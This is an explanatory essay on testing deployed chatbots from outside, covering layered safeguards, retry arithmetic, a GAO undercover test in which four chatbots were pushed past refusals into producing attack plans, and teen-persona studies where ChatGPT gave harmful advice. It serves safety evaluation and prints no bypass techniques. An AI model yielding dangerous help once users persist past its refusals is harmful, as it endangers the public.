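# Testing the safety of deployed AI models from outside, and the risk that the tests help attackers

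## What can be learned about a model by questioning it from outside

Outside testing of AI models means questioning a deployed system, without help or permission from the company that made it, and recording its responses. Testers have only black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its training or its internal workings. Anyone who opens an account has the same access. With enough patience, a tester can work out what the system refuses, what it gets wrong and what it lets through. Someone seeking harmful output can learn the same things by the same method, so people disagree about how much of this testing companies should allow and how much of their results testers should publish.

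### What sits behind the chat window

A deployed AI service combines a model with several other components. One is a set of hidden instructions, usually called the system prompt or system message, which the model receives along with the user's words. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI published with that model, explains that the company uses this message to set the rules on when the model must ask before acting on a user's computer, partly so that the company can change them quickly if a problem turns up.

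Safeguards are anything that limits harmful output. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fairly full set. Training teaches the model to refuse, or openly decline, some requests. While the model writes, small programs monitor its internal activity. If that activity suggests that harmful text is coming, the service pauses the reply and a second check determines whether to block it or let it continue. Two filters, which are separate programs that check inputs or outputs, also scan conversations. The first is fast and crude, and only checks whether the subject is biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it is, a slower model assesses what kind of threat, if any, the reply might pose, and blocks high-risk replies. OpenAI can also place users who repeatedly push at the limits under closer monitoring or on a stricter setting, or ban them.

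Other products arrange the layers differently. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, filters check the request before image generation starts and the finished image before the user sees it.

If a tester asks about viruses and gets no useful answer, the model may have declined because of its training, hidden instructions may rule out the topic, a filter may have cut off the answer, or earlier questions may have moved the account to a stricter setting. The tester sees only the combined behaviour of all these layers and can rarely tell which one acted.

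Companies often measure something other than what an outsider can test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of cybersecurity bypass attempts, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of asking that gets a system to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI ran these tests on the model alone, with the production filters switched off. An outsider who tried the same prompts on the live product would probably get fewer through, which wouldn't contradict OpenAI's result.

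Results also depend on which interface the tester uses. Many researchers use the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, because it is cheaper and easier to automate than the chat window that most of the public uses. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, found that accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API than through chat, and agreement between repeated runs was 2.1 points higher. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. These figures don't measure refusals, where the gap could be larger or smaller. There is good reason to expect one, because chat interfaces can carry moderation filters and system-prompt rules that don't apply to direct API requests, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out. *What Current AI Benchmarks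 Leave Unmeasured* (2026) tested both the ChatGPT website and the API with bias and safety questions, and deliberately made no attempt to equalise the two. That seems the right choice for finding out what customers actually get.

### The safety profile

A tester can use all this to build a safety profile, which is the pattern of what a deployed system refuses, allows and gets wrong across topics, users and phrasings.

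The most obvious thing to measure is harmful compliance, where the system helps with something it shouldn't. Needless refusal, where it turns away a harmless request, has to be measured too, because a system that refused everything would score perfectly on harm. When one falls, the other often rises. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the share of safe replies to the most severe requests rose from 94.3% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.8% with Astra, while the share of harmless requests that weren't refused fell from 98.9% to 97.8%. The biosecurity group SecureBio, testing with OpenAI's cooperation, found larger changes in the same directions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, down from 99%.

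The 99.8% and 82.9% figures come from different tests. SecureBio tested a version with safeguards switched on, which should have refused more, but it used different prompts and its own criteria for what a system should answer or refuse. Every failure rate (the share of attempts of a stated kind on which the system behaves unsafely) depends on someone's choice of such criteria.

Academics sometimes reduce the profile to a single number. In *Safety and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, Akiri, Simpson and colleagues (2025) gave nine models prompts from 24 categories of harm and combined each model's refusal rate and defect rate into one index. The index makes the models easy to rank, but the researchers reached some through public websites, one through an API, and others by downloading the weights and running them without the developer's service. The ranking therefore reflects differences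 in the services around the models as well as in the models themselves.

A profile also has to cover consistency across wordings, because a result for one wording of a request may not hold for another. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested 309 harmful requests, each reworded 25 times by another AI model that kept the meaning and used no tricks. The chance of a harmful reply often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B went from about 2 harmful replies in 10,000 to 45 in 100.

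A model's behaviour can also depend on who is using it. OpenAI applies tighter rules to people it believes are under 18, and makes the model behave more conservatively for accounts it considers higher risk. A tester who has spent a week asking alarming questions may therefore no longer see the behaviour that most users see.

Profiles also go out of date, so one without a date is of little use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* reports that companies make many updates without announcing them, so a model can change while its name stays the same. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate finding can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

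### How a test works

In most tests, the tester chooses a behaviour, collects prompts that might bring it out, gives the system each prompt several times, grades the replies, and reports how often the behaviour appeared.

Angell and colleagues ran one that shows each step clearly. The behaviour was giving harmful help to someone who asks for it outright. The prompts were 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a public collection of harmful questions, with no bypass techniques added. They put each one to five models 10,000 times. A separate AI model then scored every reply from 0 to 1 in steps of a quarter, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful. (Automatic graders make mistakes of their own.)

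What the final rate measures depends on the choice of prompts. Testers can estimate the rate in ordinary use by sampling prompts from real conversations, but a rate from prompts written to be difficult applies only to difficult cases. OpenAI gives this warning about its own safety benchmarks, which it built around cases that earlier models handled badly.

Testers need to repeat each prompt because models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that a single try puts 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category, and recommended at least three tries. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found that three tries or fewer substantially underestimate the risk. Both findings can be right, because three tries are usually enough to learn what a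 system normally does with a prompt but far too few to learn what it does occasionally.

The results from Angell and colleagues show how wide that gap can be. The middle column gives the share of the 313 requests that drew a harmful answer when each model replied once, always choosing the most likely next word. The last column gives the share that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 randomised replies.

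| Model | One reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 8-billion-parameter Llama model even went from looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples to looking less safe past about 1,000 samples per request. All five models are fairly small and open-weight (anyone can download and run them), and they had no filters around them. The percentages therefore don't carry over to a large commercial service, but the number of times a request is repeated still matters there.

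### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Two short formulas cover most of what a tester needs. Call the failure rate *p*. A single try goes safely with probability 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, *n* of them all go safely with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a failure rate of 1% and 100 tries, that comes to 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

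The second formula is for the tester who has seen no failures at all. How high could *p* still be? The usual answer is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving gives a 95% upper limit of roughly

3/*n*

So 300 tries without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%. The shortcut is too pessimistic for very small numbers of tries. For three tries without a failure, it gives an upper limit of 100%, while the exact calculation gives about 63%, which is still too high to be reassuring.

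The first formula applies equally to testers and attackers. A tester who wants a 95% chance of catching a 1% fault and an attacker who wants a 95% chance of exploiting it both need about 300 tries. On average, the attacker will succeed within 100. *The Instability of Safety* uses this calculation to estimate the average number of queries an attacker would need to get a first harmful answer. A published failure rate therefore also lets attackers estimate how many attempts they will need.

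The formulas also show that a modest test reveals little about a service with a huge number of users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy, counting the model's output before any filtering. At that rate, a million turns would contain about 86 violations, but an outsider who sampled 1,000 ordinary turns would have about an 8% chance of seeing even one, and would need around 35,000 turns for a 95% chance.

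Some methods estimate rare failures with less effort, but most need more access than a chat window provides. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples by pushing a copy of the model towards unsafe answers and then correcting the estimate for that push, which requires access to the model's weights. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the failure probability of each prompt in a small set and extrapolated from the worst of them. When they forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, their estimates were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their misuse tests. Most of those experiments relied on the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which ordinary chatbot users don't see.

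### One success against every attempt

A defender has to stop every attempt because an attacker needs only one success. OpenAI applies this standard in one of its tests, which gives automated attackers *n* attempts and passes the model only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Testers share some of the attacker's advantage, since one failure that others can reproduce is enough to prove that a fault exists, but they can't prove that a model has no faults, however many attempts it withstands.

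OpenAI replies that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps. Somebody trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated help, tailored to whatever had just gone wrong, so one bad answer would be of little use. This is a fair point about that kind of harm, but retries weaken it. Suppose a project needs five separate answers and each try has a 1% chance of producing one. An attacker who can retry without penalty needs about 500 tries on average, compared with 100 for a single answer, and a script can easily make that many. The need for several answers protects people mainly when failed tries carry a penalty, and account monitoring probably does more than refusals to impose one. The argument also doesn't apply to harms that take only one reply, such as a bad answer to a person in crisis.

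This arithmetic assumes independent tries with a fixed failure rate, which is only roughly true of real tests. Different prompts have different failure rates, so the chance of at least one failure across a set of prompts is 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). As Jones and colleagues stress, much of the risk tends to come from a few prompts with unusually high rates. If a model always fails on one prompt in 1,000 and never on the rest, a tester who draws 300 prompts at random has about a 26% chance of finding a failure. A tester who repeats one of the safe prompts 300 times has no chance, while an attacker who learns of a prompt that fails succeeds on the first try. The 3/*n* limit applies to the average failure rate over the pool the prompts came from, not to the rate for the worst prompt in it.

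Attempts also affect one another. Attackers read each refusal and adjust, so their later attempts are better. But a run of suspicious requests can trigger a stricter setting through account monitoring, which makes later attempts less likely to succeed. If the provider updates the system unannounced during a test, the tester will be averaging results from two different systems.

### Who tests from outside, and why

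Auditors, campaign groups, academics, journalists and rival firms question models from outside for different reasons. A campaign group may want evidence for a change in the law, and a rival wants to know how its own product compares. According to Brundage and colleagues, most third-party assessments of AI today rely on public information and publicly available products.

Some of these testers would never be invited by the developer, and some wouldn't want an invitation. Companies usually grant special access under private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues note that these companies can heavily influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether anyone else can read it. An outsider with an ordinary account chooses the question and the publication date, and tests the product as sold, including its filters. Brundage and colleagues still consider such testing insufficient on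 its own, because the information available from outside is often misleading and serious weaknesses can be invisible to customers.

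## The US government's undercover test of four chatbots

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), a nonpartisan agency that audits and investigates for Congress, used ordinary accounts to ask ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. All four refused at first but eventually helped. GAO describes the test in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), report number GAO-27-108814, which it completed on 16 October and released on 18 November.

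Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the test as ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of Congress's Joint Economic Committee. She will take over the Senate Homeland Security Committee in January and plans an early hearing on AI risks, according to *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026).

### How GAO set up the test

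After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, a bombing that would cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid that would cause economic harm. It then picked the four most popular generative AI platforms as of April 2026, based on usage statistics. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the GAO report, Brinsa (2026) adds that the statistics came from a survey and from data on US web traffic.

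GAO randomly split the four platforms between the two scenarios, two to each. This kept the investigators from pairing a product with the scenario they expected it to do badly on. GAO also gave each platform a random letter from A to D and published the results only under those letters.

The investigators used invented identities and posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI. They started on free accounts and later bought consumer subscriptions to Claude, Gemini and Grok for higher usage limits, so getting the information took time but little money. Secrecy mattered because a company that knew about the test could have watched the accounts more closely or applied stricter settings to them.

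Brinsa also writes that GAO's investigators would end a test once a platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. Each test was therefore a long effort with many prompts, which matters for interpreting the result.

GAO considered information viable if someone could probably act on a plan based on it. GAO didn't try to judge whether an attack would succeed, which would also depend on things like traffic, weather and the police.

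To check whether each plan was viable, the investigators asked experts which parts they could safely verify. They then did research, visited suggested locations and looked for some of the materials. They also consulted a bomb squad commander from a big-city fire department and a director at an association of electric companies. They didn't build or attack anything, and GAO acknowledges that it couldn't verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. When GAO calls a plan "viable", it is giving an informed opinion backed by spot checks.

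Mascaro reports that in those checks, investigators found misplaced roads in one plan and an obstacle at the site of another. GAO still judged the information from all four platforms sufficient. That seems reasonable, since an attacker who visited the site could notice the same errors.

### What the investigators found

All four platforms gave the investigators information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. The prompts set off safeguards on each platform, such as refusals, removal of information or account suspension, but the investigators got past them with techniques that GAO describes as common. Each test took less than 12 hours, under half the time allowed, though GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

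According to Brinsa, the investigators began with prewritten prompts from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, and these failed on all four platforms. Only the investigators' own follow-up prompts worked. The failure of the prewritten prompts counts in the companies' favour, but tests that rely on published prompts can mislead. Companies can prepare for those prompts, and a system that resists all of them may still fail against a person who keeps trying.

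One company suspended the undercover account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether safeguards or errors had caused the deletions.

### What one success proves

GAO tested each platform once. Suppose it repeated one of those tests thousands of times, with the same product, scenario and investigators. How large a share of the repeats could succeed?

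One success in one trial rules out almost nothing about how often the safeguards give way. They could give way every time, or in only 2.5% of repeats, in which case a single test would still succeed one time in 40. The standard "exact" 95% interval runs from 2.5% to 100%, because it excludes only rates so low that a single test would succeed less than 2.5% of the time.

More trials narrow the interval quickly. When all *n* of *n* trials succeed, its lower end is 0.025^(1/*n*):

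| Successes | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 4 of 4 | 40% to 100% |
| 10 of 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 96% to 100% |

All four of GAO's tests succeeded, so the second row applies if the 40% refers to the average of the four platforms' success rates. Read that way, the result is substantial evidence about the group, but any one of the four could still resist most attacks. This reading also assumes that the tests didn't affect one another, which is doubtful if the investigators improved from one platform to the next. And it doesn't extend to other chatbots or other kinds of attack. GAO itself says that its sample was not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans. The Coverage Split Over the Word "Failed"* (2026), a machine-written comparison of how 11 outlets covered the report.

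All these percentages are for whole tests of up to 24 working hours. The failure rate for a single reply can be far lower. Brinsa reports that OpenAI told GAO it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and found that three fell short of its current policy, a failure rate of about 0.9% by the company's own grading. At that rate, 325 independent replies have about a 95% chance of including at least one bad one, so a service can handle 99% of replies properly and still give a bad one to nearly everyone who persists for a day.

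Brinsa takes OpenAI's figures as evidence that grading replies one at a time misses the combined effect of a conversation. That may be right, but the three substandard replies could also have supplied the dangerous part of the plan, in which case better refusals would fix the problem. If the plan was instead built from replies that each looked acceptable, OpenAI would have to judge whole conversations, which is harder to do without also blocking a lot of innocent research.

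A single success on each product shows that a persistent person with a consumer account could get past its safeguards, as sold in April 2026. For attacks that could kill many people, one success matters a lot, because an attacker who fails can often open another account and try again. Hours of effort are probably a more useful measure here than a success rate, and GAO provides one rough measurement of them for each platform.

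It is much less certain how many would-be attackers could do the same. The investigators pretended to know little about AI, but they were professionals who had studied earlier tests and could consult experts. A real novice might take much longer, or give up after the first refusals.

### The missing comparison

In the summary of *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO acknowledges that the information "wasn't new". In its view, the platforms added speed by turning existing material into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. This may be the most important claim in the report, but the investigators timed only the four chatbots and didn't run the same test on anyone working without one.

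A fuller experiment would recruit actual novices and give them all the same task and time limit. Some would have a chatbot, and the others would have only a search engine (with AI-written summaries switched off) and a library. Experts would then grade the plans without knowing which group had produced them. Researchers call the difference between the groups uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the AI than without it.

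Chatbots very probably do save time on a task like this, as they do on much ordinary research. They can gather scattered material, fit it together and answer follow-up questions, and GAO is particularly worried that they could fill gaps in the knowledge of less-skilled people. But GAO's testers spent part of their time getting past refusals, which they wouldn't have faced with library books. The chatbots also put roads in the wrong place, an error that a good map would have avoided. The time saved could be months or only a day or two, and a regulator would need to respond quite differently in each case.

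Cases outside the laboratory don't settle how much chatbots help attackers either, since nobody can observe the same person planning the same crime without one. They do show that people with violent aims use chatbots. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. It also reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help.

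### Did the safeguards fail?

GAO wrote in its report that its prompts triggered the safeguards and that its investigators then circumvented them. According to The Stochastic Parrot, Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of IT and cybersecurity, said more bluntly that the safeguards had "failed", but he noted that GAO had tested each company only once.

News outlets also differed over whether to say that the safeguards failed or that the investigators bypassed them. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) says in its summary that guardrails "failed to prevent" the investigators from developing plans, while the summary of *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says that investigators "could bypass safeguards". FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*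 (2026) doesn't mention safeguards in its headline.

Both descriptions are accurate, and they're useful for different purposes. "Circumvented" helps an engineer find the weakness. The systems recognised at least some of the requests as dangerous, so the weakness lay in what they allowed afterwards. "Failed" can leave the impression that the safeguards did nothing, when they blocked every prewritten prompt and slowed the investigators down, though GAO's results don't show by how much.

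Still, a safeguard is meant to keep dangerous help from people who want to misuse it, and Walsh's word is accurate by that standard. A refusal has little value if the same user can get the information later that day. But Walsh's qualifier about a single test is also necessary, because a safeguard that failed once may hold at other times.

The late suspension is harder to judge. Brinsa dismisses it because the plan had already got out, which is true. But a real attacker would still have to prepare and travel, so a company that spotted the conversation a day later could still prevent the attack if it alerted the police in time instead of just closing the account.

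### How the companies replied

All four companies sent GAO written comments. Anthropic's fill six pages of the report, OpenAI's four, Google's three and SpaceXAI's one. (SpaceXAI makes Grok.) Mascaro gives the main points of each:

- Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. It wrote that "we take the finding seriously" but that it couldn't verify GAO's findings.
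- Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models and wrote that it continues to improve them.
- OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond to the findings, "as well as the work that remains".
- SpaceXAI wrote that it "continues to work diligently" to improve safety with each model release.

The companies also told GAO that they test their systems continually, use several layers of security and have improved their models and safeguards since the spring, according to ABC News. None of this contradicts the central finding. Google's point about earlier models is fair, because about seven months passed between the tests and the report's release, and chatbots change a lot in that time. The report is therefore limited evidence about the products on sale in November, and only a new test could show whether those products would have resisted.

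Anthropic's complaint is harder to assess. ABC News reports that GAO shared its findings with companies that asked for them, but it isn't clear how much detail GAO gave them. To verify the result, a company would want the full conversations and the version of the model that produced them. A company that received only a summary would know that a problem existed but not what to fix.

### What GAO published and what it withheld

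GAO named the four platforms and described the scenarios, but it identified the platforms only by letter when it reported their outcomes, and it didn't disclose which letter stood for which company. It also re-created one platform's timeline with parts redacted and printed an altered version of an image that another platform had made. It withheld the bypass techniques, the specific results and the details of which models it had tested to keep others from misusing the work.

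The report therefore doesn't help a customer choose the safest chatbot. For example, GAO describes the late enforcement but doesn't identify which company suspended the account or which two deleted parts of the chat history.

Revealing the names would have added very little to the main results, though. The attempts succeeded on all four platforms, so the names would not have shown which platform was safer. Even if one platform had resisted its single attempt, the interval for its success rate would have been 0% to 97.5%, which overlaps almost completely with the 2.5% to 100% for the others. And if a platform in the bombing scenario had done better than one in the grid scenario, nobody could have said whether the product or the topic made the difference.

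To compare the products reliably, GAO would have to test each one many times in both scenarios. Distinguishing a product whose safeguards fail in 90% of such tests from one whose safeguards fail in 50% would require roughly 20 tests of each, and even then GAO would have only an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. For four products and one scenario, that is about 80 tests. At up to 12 hours each, they could take about 960 working hours, not including the time needed to check the plans.

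The missing model details and techniques are probably a greater loss than the missing names. Without them, outside researchers can't repeat the test or check whether the improvements the companies describe would have changed the result. GAO could run that check itself and publish only a yes or no, which would give attackers little help. Its investigators would have to try new approaches as well as the old prompts, since a company may have blocked those prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

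## Tests of chatbots through teenage accounts

GAO's investigators invented identities so that the companies wouldn't recognise them. Persona testing uses an invented identity to find out how a service treats a particular kind of user. The tester opens an account as a 13-year-old, for example, behaves as a child of that age might, and records the responses.

A test through the API can't show this, because an API request normally comes with no registered age, linked parent or account history. ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced in August 2026, is a collection of settings, hidden instructions, filters and interface features rather than a separate model. These switch on when OpenAI knows or suspects that a user is aged 13 to 17. To find out whether a warning reaches a parent, a tester has to set up both the teenager's and the parent's accounts and wait to see if it arrives.

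Persona tests are most informative when testers also send the same prompts from an adult's account. Any consistent difference in the replies then probably comes from the age setting. Without this comparison, a bad reply to a 13-year-old's account may only mean that the chatbot gives everyone bad replies.

### The Fake Friend study

For *Fake Friend* (2025), researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, opened three free ChatGPT accounts, each registered to a 13-year-old in the United States. They played a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy curious about alcohol and drugs. For each character, they wrote 20 prompts to reflect what such a teenager might ask. They spent up to two hours on each list. When ChatGPT refused, they gave simple excuses for asking, and they accepted its offers to continue when these seemed likely to lead to harmful answers.

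ChatGPT gave harmful answers to 45 of the 60 prompts. Two of the three accounts received a harmful answer within two minutes of registration. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and found that ChatGPT typically gave a warning, then gave detailed, personalised plans, according to PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*.

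The study's best-known figure, 53%, comes from a separate test. The researchers sent each of the 60 prompts to the API 20 times, using the model they thought closest to the one in the chat window, and labelled all 1,200 replies by hand. A reply counted as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 replies harmful. The share was 66% for replies about eating disorders, 50% for those about substance abuse and 44% for those about suicide and self-harm.

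So the 53% isn't a rate for teenage accounts, although Vilcarino (2025), in *AI Gave Them Harmful Advice Half the Time*, described the 1,200 replies as coming from the conversations with the fake teenagers.

The API gave a harmful reply to 36 of the 60 prompts in at least one of 20 tries, compared with 45 in the accounts, even though the chat product has extra filters. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that ChatGPT's hidden instructions may make it more compliant. But the researchers could also argue with refusals in the chat window, and the earlier conversation gave ChatGPT more context, so the real difference between the products may be smaller.

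### What the 53% is a share of

All 638 harmful replies came from those 36 prompts, or 89% of the 720 replies to them. The other 24 prompts produced none. A prompt that produced any harmful replies usually produced them most of the time, and the overall rate depends heavily on which 60 questions were on the list. Replacing ten of the 24 safe prompts with ten more like the 36 would have raised the overall rate to about 68%, and replacing ten of the 36 with safe prompts would have lowered it to about 38%.

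The list of prompts also mixed direct requests for dangerous help with questions such as whether steroids make people taller or which foods relieve stress. That's a reasonable way to look for faults, but the prompts weren't a random sample from teenagers' real conversations.

To get from the study's figure to the share of teenagers' messages that receive a harmful reply, one would need

*q* × *f* + (1 − *q*) × *g*

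where *q* is the share of their messages that resemble the test prompts, *f* is the failure rate on those messages and *g* is the failure rate on everything else. The API test estimates only *f*, and only for its own wordings and without a teenage account. Suppose *f* really is 53% and *g* is close to zero. If one message in 1,000 resembles the test prompts, about one in 1,900 gets a harmful reply. If one in 100 does, it's about one in 190. OpenAI could estimate *q* from its records, but an outsider can't.

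Even a low overall rate of one in 1,900 would mean about 530 harmful replies per million messages, and many of them would go to the teenagers in most danger. For a teenager who is already asking such questions, *f* matters far more than the average over all messages, including homework questions.

OpenAI responded that it was still refining the chatbot, PBS reported. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, and in January 2026 it announced that it would estimate users' ages and automatically give those it judged to be under 18 a more protected version. Both address gaps that the study had criticised. It's hard to know how much the study influenced these changes, because OpenAI was also under other pressure. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* mentions one source of it, a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old.

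### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

The nonprofit Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families, ran a larger test a year later through its Youth AI Safety Institute. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) compares ChatGPT before and after the August launch. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. They used free and paid accounts with registered ages from 13 to 17, some linked to a parent's account, and several accounts with a registered age of 19.

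The Institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it. Its summary describes five main failures:

- Parents of new accounts received no alerts about explicit talk of suicide, self-harm or disordered eating.
- ChatGPT often failed to direct teenagers in crisis to professional help.
- It still talked like a friend.
- Teenagers could easily get around Study mode, which is meant to give hints instead of answers.
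- Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the user claimed to be 13.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play, and it generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food.

Before the crisis test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table gives the share of replies to those 201 prompts, on accounts registered to 13-year-olds, that included each kind of help.

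| Help offered | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| General medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| Any of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The Institute's statement that ChatGPT missed "more than one in four" referrals comes from the 74% referral rate. That rate covers only prompts that psychiatrists had judged to need a referral, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of teenagers' conversations go wrong. A reply that told the teenager only to talk to a parent counted as a miss. The rate also isn't comparable with the 53% in *Fake Friend*, which counted harmful content rather than missing help.

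The fall from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and could easily be chance. Hotline referrals fell by more overall. They fell from 63% to 3% on depression prompts but rose from 4% to 58% on substance use prompts. The Institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the model between the two periods, so these changes may have nothing to do with the teen settings. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies to ADHD questions that didn't need one, and teenagers who keep seeing hotline numbers for no reason may stop reading them.

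*Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the wider picture, saying its larger-scale data shows that under-18s were shown more hotline resources over the period. Both findings could be right, because the Institute repeated the same prompts, whereas OpenAI's figure covers real users, whose questions may have changed. The increase could also include more unnecessary hotline displays.

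The sharpest disagreement was over alerts to parents. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for a few minutes to an hour. None of these parent accounts received an alert. The Institute received four alerts during the rest of the testing, which lasted weeks. Before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first serious disclosure and another arrived three days after. The two alerts after the launch arrived within an hour. The Institute concluded that alerts seem to depend more on a long history of worrying conversations than on how serious any one message is.

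OpenAI explains the missing alerts by saying that alerts don't work until the accounts have been linked for about three hours. In ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company argues that most of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. The Institute found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it didn't publish how many were in each group. Accounts linked too recently can't be used to judge whether the system recognises a crisis. If only five had been linked long enough and none triggered an alert, that result would still be consistent with a system that sends an alert up to 45% of the time.

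Still, the delay can't explain the silence on accounts that had been linked for longer. A worried parent who linked accounts one evening would also have had little reason to expect three hours without protection. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help page after reviewing the draft assessment.

OpenAI's defence is stronger on age prediction. The testers spent seven days sending about 1,000 prompts from accounts registered to 19-year-olds, and ChatGPT sometimes acknowledged that it was talking to a 13-year-old without switching out of the adult version. But OpenAI told Fried that its system can take up to two weeks to make a prediction, and that users get some extra protection in the meantime. The test shows that a child can spend a week in the adult version, which is a problem in itself, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT never switches.

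Whether the homework results count as a failure depends partly on what the product is for. With Study mode off, ChatGPT completed the assignment in all 80 runs, after showing a reminder about Study mode in 91% of them. Teenagers could also leave Study mode during hours set by their parents. OpenAI says this flexibility is deliberate, but a parent who thought the setting prevented teenagers from leaving would reasonably call it a failure.

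To test friend-like talk, the testers put 168 prompts to a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, before and after the launch, and found most of the replies functionally identical. Robbie Torney, who runs AI programmes at Common Sense Media, said the new version "isn't actually acting that differently" from the old one (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*). His description fits these conversations better than it fits the crisis replies, which became about half as long and lost most of their follow-up questions.

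### Meta's tests of its rivals

Both groups published their methods, and the Institute showed OpenAI a draft. Meta tested its competitors' chatbots without publishing its methods or showing them a draft. WIRED revealed the project in June 2026, and The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots* summarises WIRED's findings. Hundreds of people working through the contractor Covalen created accounts with false under-18 birthdates on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, sent prompts and images, and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, which finished in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. The work was still going on in April 2026.

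Meta's contractors used prompts designed to draw out answers that safeguards should block. WIRED saw one list of 3,748 prompts. Hundreds were about suicide and self-harm, hundreds more were about eating disorders, and at least 239 involved sex or romance. Many were written as if by a child in crisis. No failure rate has become public, and even 45,000 prompts of this kind couldn't show how often teenagers' ordinary conversations go wrong.

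Meta called the testing "responsible, industry-standard practice" and said it doesn't train its own models on such comparisons. The Decoder notes that the documents WIRED reviewed don't show what Meta did with the data. The three rivals' terms of service prohibit this kind of testing, and none of them had authorised it. Character.AI said the work violated its terms. Google said it hadn't approved the tests and that its own checks showed Gemini following its policies. OpenAI said only that it was looking into the matter. There's no sign that any of them fixed anything because of Meta's findings, and they probably couldn't have, since Meta hadn't told them about the tests.

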